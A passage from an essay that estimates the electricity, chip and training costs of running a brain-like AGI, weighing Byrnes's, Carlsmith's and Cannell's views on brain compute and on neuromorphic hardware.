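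Byrnes had remembered the brain's power as 12 watts, which would have given an electricity cost of $12 an hour. He found an article with that number, apparently based on a fifth of women's average resting energy use and some odd rounding. He trusted a 1957 source more because it gave 20 watts directly. He lowered his multiplier to 1,000, so he could say that the electricity would cost "well below" his minimum wage instead of just below it.

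The break-even point is 14.25 ÷ (0.02 × 0.10), or about 7,100 times the brain's power. It depends heavily on the price of electricity. The reader had recently received a quote of around $0.40 per kilowatt-hour for space in a data centre, a price that also has to cover things like cooling, backup power and security:

| Power compared with a brain | Power | Cost per hour at $0.10 | Cost per hour at $0.40 |
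|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $2 | $8 |
| 7,125 times | 142.5 kW | $14.25 | $57 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $20 | $80 |

The reader agreed that people would build a first AGI even if it were a million times less efficient than a brain, but thought that one costing around $60 an hour might not change much unless it could do highly skilled work. The minimum wage is also a low wage to compare against for a machine that can do such work. At $60 an hour and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the break-even point rises to 30,000 times the brain's power.

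Current AI hardware falls within this range. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs draws up to about 10 kilowatts, 500 times as much as a brain, and its electricity costs about $1 an hour. A more recent Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, which costs $12 an hour. If one AGI needed the whole rack and cooling added a fifth to the bill, its electricity would cost $14.40 an hour, slightly more than Byrnes's minimum wage.

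### How much computing a brain does

How much hardware an AGI needs depends partly on how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate this. He expressed the estimates in FLOP/s, the number of additions or multiplications a computer performs per second.

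One method counts the signals that pass through synapses. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one spike a second, and imitating the effect of each spike takes 10 operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The other methods scale up from computer models that do the job of a small piece of the brain, calculate the most computing that physics allows with the energy the brain uses, or compare communication inside brains and computers. The communication estimates were especially tentative and ranged from 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

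Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. The right software might be very hard to write, so enough computing power alone wouldn't produce an AGI.

Byrnes later argued for a lower number in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, can do about that much. He also thinks the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's memory.

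A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* accepted 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second as the better middle estimate but objected to comparing it with a GPU's top speed. A GPU reaches that speed only on dense matrix multiplication, while the brain's signals are very sparse. A GPU running a brain-like network might therefore spend most of its operations on inactive connections, unless someone found a dense algorithm that did the same job.

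At the other extreme, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that running the brain's algorithms would take 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he considered an underestimate, and concluded that this would be infeasible this century. Byrnes replied in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* that nobody knew yet whether brain-like algorithms would need a lot of compute. Some of the most brain-like programs he knew of seemed to need a lot of compute to scale up, but he thought this was weak evidence because nobody had made an industrial-scale effort to run them efficiently.

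The electricity sum can be repeated for each of these estimates. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI and draws 700 watts. Suppose it costs $30,000 and runs continuously for five years, or 43,800 hours. Each GPU then uses 7 cents of electricity an hour and costs about 68 cents an hour to buy:

| Computing needed (FLOP/s) | H100s | Power | Electricity per hour | GPUs per hour |
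|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 70 W | $0.007 | $0.07 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 W | $0.07 | $0.68 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kW | $7 | $68 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 MW | $70,000 | $680,000 |

These figures assume that the GPUs always run at full speed. If the software achieved only a tenth of that, the cost in every row would be ten times higher. The machine's electricity alone costs as much as Byrnes's minimum wage at about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes's argument therefore holds easily for Carlsmith's central estimate but not at all for Dettmers's.

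### The cost of the chips

Byrnes's calculation leaves out the cost of hardware, which is almost ten times the cost of electricity in this example. With both included, a machine with about 19 GPUs costs the same as the $14.25 hourly wage. It draws 13 kilowatts, about 660 times the brain's power. A machine using 1,000 times the brain's power, Byrnes's figure, would need about 29 GPUs and cost nearly $22 an hour. The corrected claim is therefore true of the electricity cost but not of the total cost, at least at these prices.

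Energy efficiency alone would give neuromorphic hardware only a small cost advantage, because electricity makes up about 9% of the total cost. A chip that used no power but cost as much as a GPU would save about 9%, while a chip that used as much power as a GPU but cost half as much would save about 45%. Neuromorphic chips would therefore have to be cheap for the work they do as well as efficient, which is difficult because many of them need large amounts of on-chip memory.

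Memory could also make conventional hardware far more expensive than the table suggests. A computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models disputed Byrnes's memory estimate. He multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, allowed one byte per connection, and got 68 terabytes, over 5,000 times Byrnes's figure. Storing that would take about 960 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, costing $24 million. Spread over five years, the GPUs alone would cost almost $550 an hour.

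No employer would pay that to replace someone on the minimum wage. But 960 GPUs have far more computing power than a single brain-sized network needs, so they could run many copies at once. If they ran 1,000 copies, the GPUs would cost about 55 cents an hour per copy. The cost of an AGI on conventional chips therefore depends heavily on whether its copies can share memory.

### Cannell's case for brain-like hardware

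The most detailed case for brain-like chips is *Brain Efficiency*, by Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware. He estimates that the brain runs on 10 watts, and thinks no conventional learning machine could be much more efficient on that budget. He expects the first AGIs to run on GPUs, but thinks later ones will need more brain-like hardware to match the brain's efficiency.

Much of his argument is about moving data. A GPU keeps most of its data in memory chips about 3 centimetres (3 × 10⁷ nanometres) away from its processor. Cannell estimates that sending a bit along a wire takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, and that a brain-sized network has about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths. Reading them all once takes

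10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁹ × 3 × 10⁷ = 3,000 joules

Doing this 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, which costs $30 an hour at Byrnes's electricity price. In the brain, each synapse stores its own strength locally, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than connections.

Cannell estimates that holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 GPUs, but that about 1,000 copies of the network could share them, each using 1 kilowatt or less. Brain-like hardware might eventually reduce this to about 10 watts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cut each copy's electricity bill from at most 10 cents an hour to about a tenth of a cent. So even if Cannell is right about the physics, the saving would be trivial for anyone who wants one more worker.

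The saving is much larger if the copies can't share their connection strengths. Cannell compares a GPU system running 1,000 instances of one mind at human speed with a neuromorphic system running 1,000 instances of each of 1,000 different minds at 100 times human speed. He says nobody would choose the GPUs if both systems cost the same. But the equal price is an assumption, and he is comparing existing GPUs with a machine that nobody has built. Such a machine would matter most for AGIs that kept changing their own connections as they learned.

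A commenter objected that Cannell was treating energy as a much tighter limit than it is. The commenter argued that an AI that used a billion kilograms of cheese a second would also be impractical, but nobody thinks "cheese efficiency" will decide the future of AI. Developers can buy more energy, the commenter said, and they care more about what their systems can do than about energy efficiency. Cannell replied that energy limits how many agents people can afford to run and how fast those agents can think. Both agreed that the first AGI could feasibly be 100 or even 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, but not a billion times.

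Cannell's claims about physics are more controversial. He starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. He argues that erasing bits reliably takes about 50 times as much, and that sending them along wires requires a similar minimum energy. He estimates that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

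*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes both steps. Storing a bit reliably may take more energy, but a computer could in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. The post also calculates that physics allows a digital 8-bit multiplication to use less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of 6,000 for an analog one.

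Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He doubts that anyone will soon build practical computers that do. His position is reasonable, but it makes his limit a judgment about engineering, which future engineers could prove wrong.

A prize contest then tested the claims further. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that one winner calculated the heat lost in a real 100-metre coaxial cable as about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, while the minimum Cannell claimed was around 10. Wires on chips use 10 to 100, but the contestant attributed this to practical design constraints. Byrnes, another winner, argued that the standard formulas for electrical wires work at this scale and don't support Cannell's model.

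The contest's organiser, a self-described layman, had been sympathetic to Cannell and became much more sceptical. He still found many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers sensible. Moving data uses a lot of energy in real chips, whether or not physics requires it, so the practical case for putting memory beside computation doesn't depend on the brain being close to a fundamental limit. But if the limits are looser than Cannell thinks, other kinds of chip have more room to improve.

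Cannell also uses "neuromorphic" broadly, sometimes for any chip that combines memory and computation. Byrnes could accept such a chip without changing his mind about spikes. A clocked digital processor with a lot of memory beside its circuits would fit Cannell's description fairly well and be close to the chip Byrnes expects.

### Robots and portable devices

Energy matters much more to a machine that carries its own battery. Suppose a humanoid robot has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and its motors draw 500 watts. A computer drawing 20 kilowatts would drain the battery in about six minutes. A 700-watt GPU would let the robot run for an hour and forty minutes, and a 20-watt computer for almost four hours. Cutting the computer's power to 2 watts would add only about eight minutes, because the motors would already be using nearly all the energy.

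Cannell thinks energy efficiency is extremely important for robots, and that robotics has lagged behind the rest of AI partly for lack of it. Rager and Webster argue on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI is moving from central computing clusters to devices spread around the world. They say this gives companies a reason to develop neuromorphic hardware, which can be smaller and faster and use less power.

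Byrnes responds to this kind of argument by saying that an AGI doesn't have to be portable. He imagines one that fills a server rack and can do any remote job. It would be perhaps 1,000 times bulkier than a brain, but would probably still take up less space than an office worker in a cubicle. A robot could also get its instructions from an AGI in a data centre and carry only a small computer for balance and quick reactions.

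Robots can't always rely on AI running in a remote data center. A robot in a mine or on a battlefield may lose its connection, and some owners won't want to send video from their homes to a company. These are good reasons to expect a market for efficient chips, and perhaps for neuromorphic ones, but they don't make such chips necessary for AGI. An AGI that could only do office work and science would already change the world enormously.

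### Many copies and the electricity grid

A single AGI's electricity bill may be small, but total power demand would be large if companies want millions of them. A one-gigawatt data centre could run 50,000 AGIs at 20 kilowatts each, a million at 1 kilowatt, or 50 million at the brain's 20 watts.

Byrnes argued that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them, since making chips is much harder than making solar panels. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for at most 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts each, but he agreed that GPU production was by far the tighter limit at the time. Byrnes also thinks a few thousand AGIs could be enough to transform the world, for good or ill, and this could happen long before anyone had to find power for millions.

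Power has become a more pressing limit since then. By 2026, companies planning large data centres often waited years for grid connections, and some were building their own power plants. Solar panels are easy to make, but a 20-kilowatt machine running continuously would need about 250 of them, assuming each produces 400 watts in full sun and a fifth of that on average. It would also need batteries, land and permits. Byrnes may still be right over a decade or two, but electricity can be the scarcer resource over a few years.

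When power is scarce, saving it is worth more than its price suggests. If a company can't get more than one gigawatt, halving the energy each AGI uses lets it run twice as many and earn money from all of them. The saving on the electricity bill might be tiny by comparison. Energy efficiency is then worth paying a lot for, even when electricity costs only 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Limited power favors any efficient chip, not only neuromorphic ones, and the energy savings measured on neuromorphic chips have so far come mostly from running small models and serving single users. Companies short of power can also improve their algorithms, use fewer bits for each number, or buy conventional chips designed for the task.

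### Competition and training

The commenter who defended neuromorphic hardware under the 2020 post thought energy efficiency would eventually become so important that someone, or perhaps an AGI, would design an event-based system that outcompeted the others. He also thought spiking hardware could be good at Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates probabilities by generating many random examples, with the tradeoff that it would run other kinds of programs less well.

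This is plausible in the long run, since small savings matter when companies sell nearly identical products. But competition on cost usually starts after someone has a working product. While developers are still changing their algorithms, a chip that runs many algorithms fairly well is more useful to them than one that runs an outdated one extremely cheaply. Conventional chips also have an advantage because companies have spent years writing software for GPUs.

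Training could use far more energy than running a single AGI does. If training took as much computation as a brain does in about 30 years, or a billion seconds, it would require 10²⁴ operations, assuming the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about 700,000 GPU-hours and use $49,000 worth of electricity. The GPUs would add roughly $480,000 to the cost.

Those GPU-hours equal nearly 1,000 GPUs running for a month. *Brain Efficiency* gives a similar estimate of about a month or less on roughly 1,000 GPUs, for about $1 million, provided that someone first works out what is still unknown about the brain. If an AGI needed 100 times as much training as a person, the electricity would still cost only about $5 million. Developers would also have to pay for failed experiments, which might cost much more than the final run.

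Developers pay to train a model only once, however many copies they run. Neuromorphic chips are also least ready for training, since developers still train most of their networks on GPUs. Expensive training gives companies a reason to want better hardware, but for now it makes them more dependent on conventional chips. That could change if someone learned to train large networks on neuromorphic chips themselves, using local learning rules.

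### Specialised chips and companies betting on efficiency

The cost argument helps explain why Byrnes in 2020 gave spikes less than a 10% chance of featuring in the first ASIC able to run a human-level AGI algorithm. If AGI can run profitably on an ordinary digital design, its builders have little reason to delay it by inventing an unfamiliar one.

The forecast is harder to judge if AGI develops from today's language models. Companies already run these models on ASICs such as Google's TPUs, which are clocked digital chips that don't use spikes. The first ASIC able to run an AGI might be one designed before anyone knew how to build AGI. If the missing algorithms turn out to be very different from today's, as Byrnes expects, engineers will have more freedom to choose a new design but less time to develop it.

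Some investors have bet on brain-like efficiency anyway. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, invested in Rain AI, a San Francisco company originally called Rain Neuromorphics. In 2019, OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million worth of Rain's chips. Rain first worked on analog networks of memristors and later on digital chips that compute inside their memory. Neither approach depends on spikes. In 2025, the company was reportedly looking for a buyer after a large funding round fell through, and by the start of 2026 it had not become a significant supplier of AI chips.

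Unconventional AI is a newer and much better-funded attempt. It wants to build computers as energy-efficient as biology by using the physical behaviour of circuits to do more of the computing. This approach could include spikes but doesn't require them. The company's founder, Naveen Rao, has a doctorate in neuroscience and previously sold an AI chip company to Intel. In December 2025, Unconventional AI announced $475 million in initial funding at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. At the start of 2026, it was a research project with no chip on the market.

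The money shows that experienced investors think energy could become an important limit on AI, which is some evidence against dismissing the problem. It is much weaker evidence for using spikes, because both companies aimed for the brain's efficiency but left themselves free to reach it in other ways, much as Byrnes would copy the brain's algorithms without its neurons.
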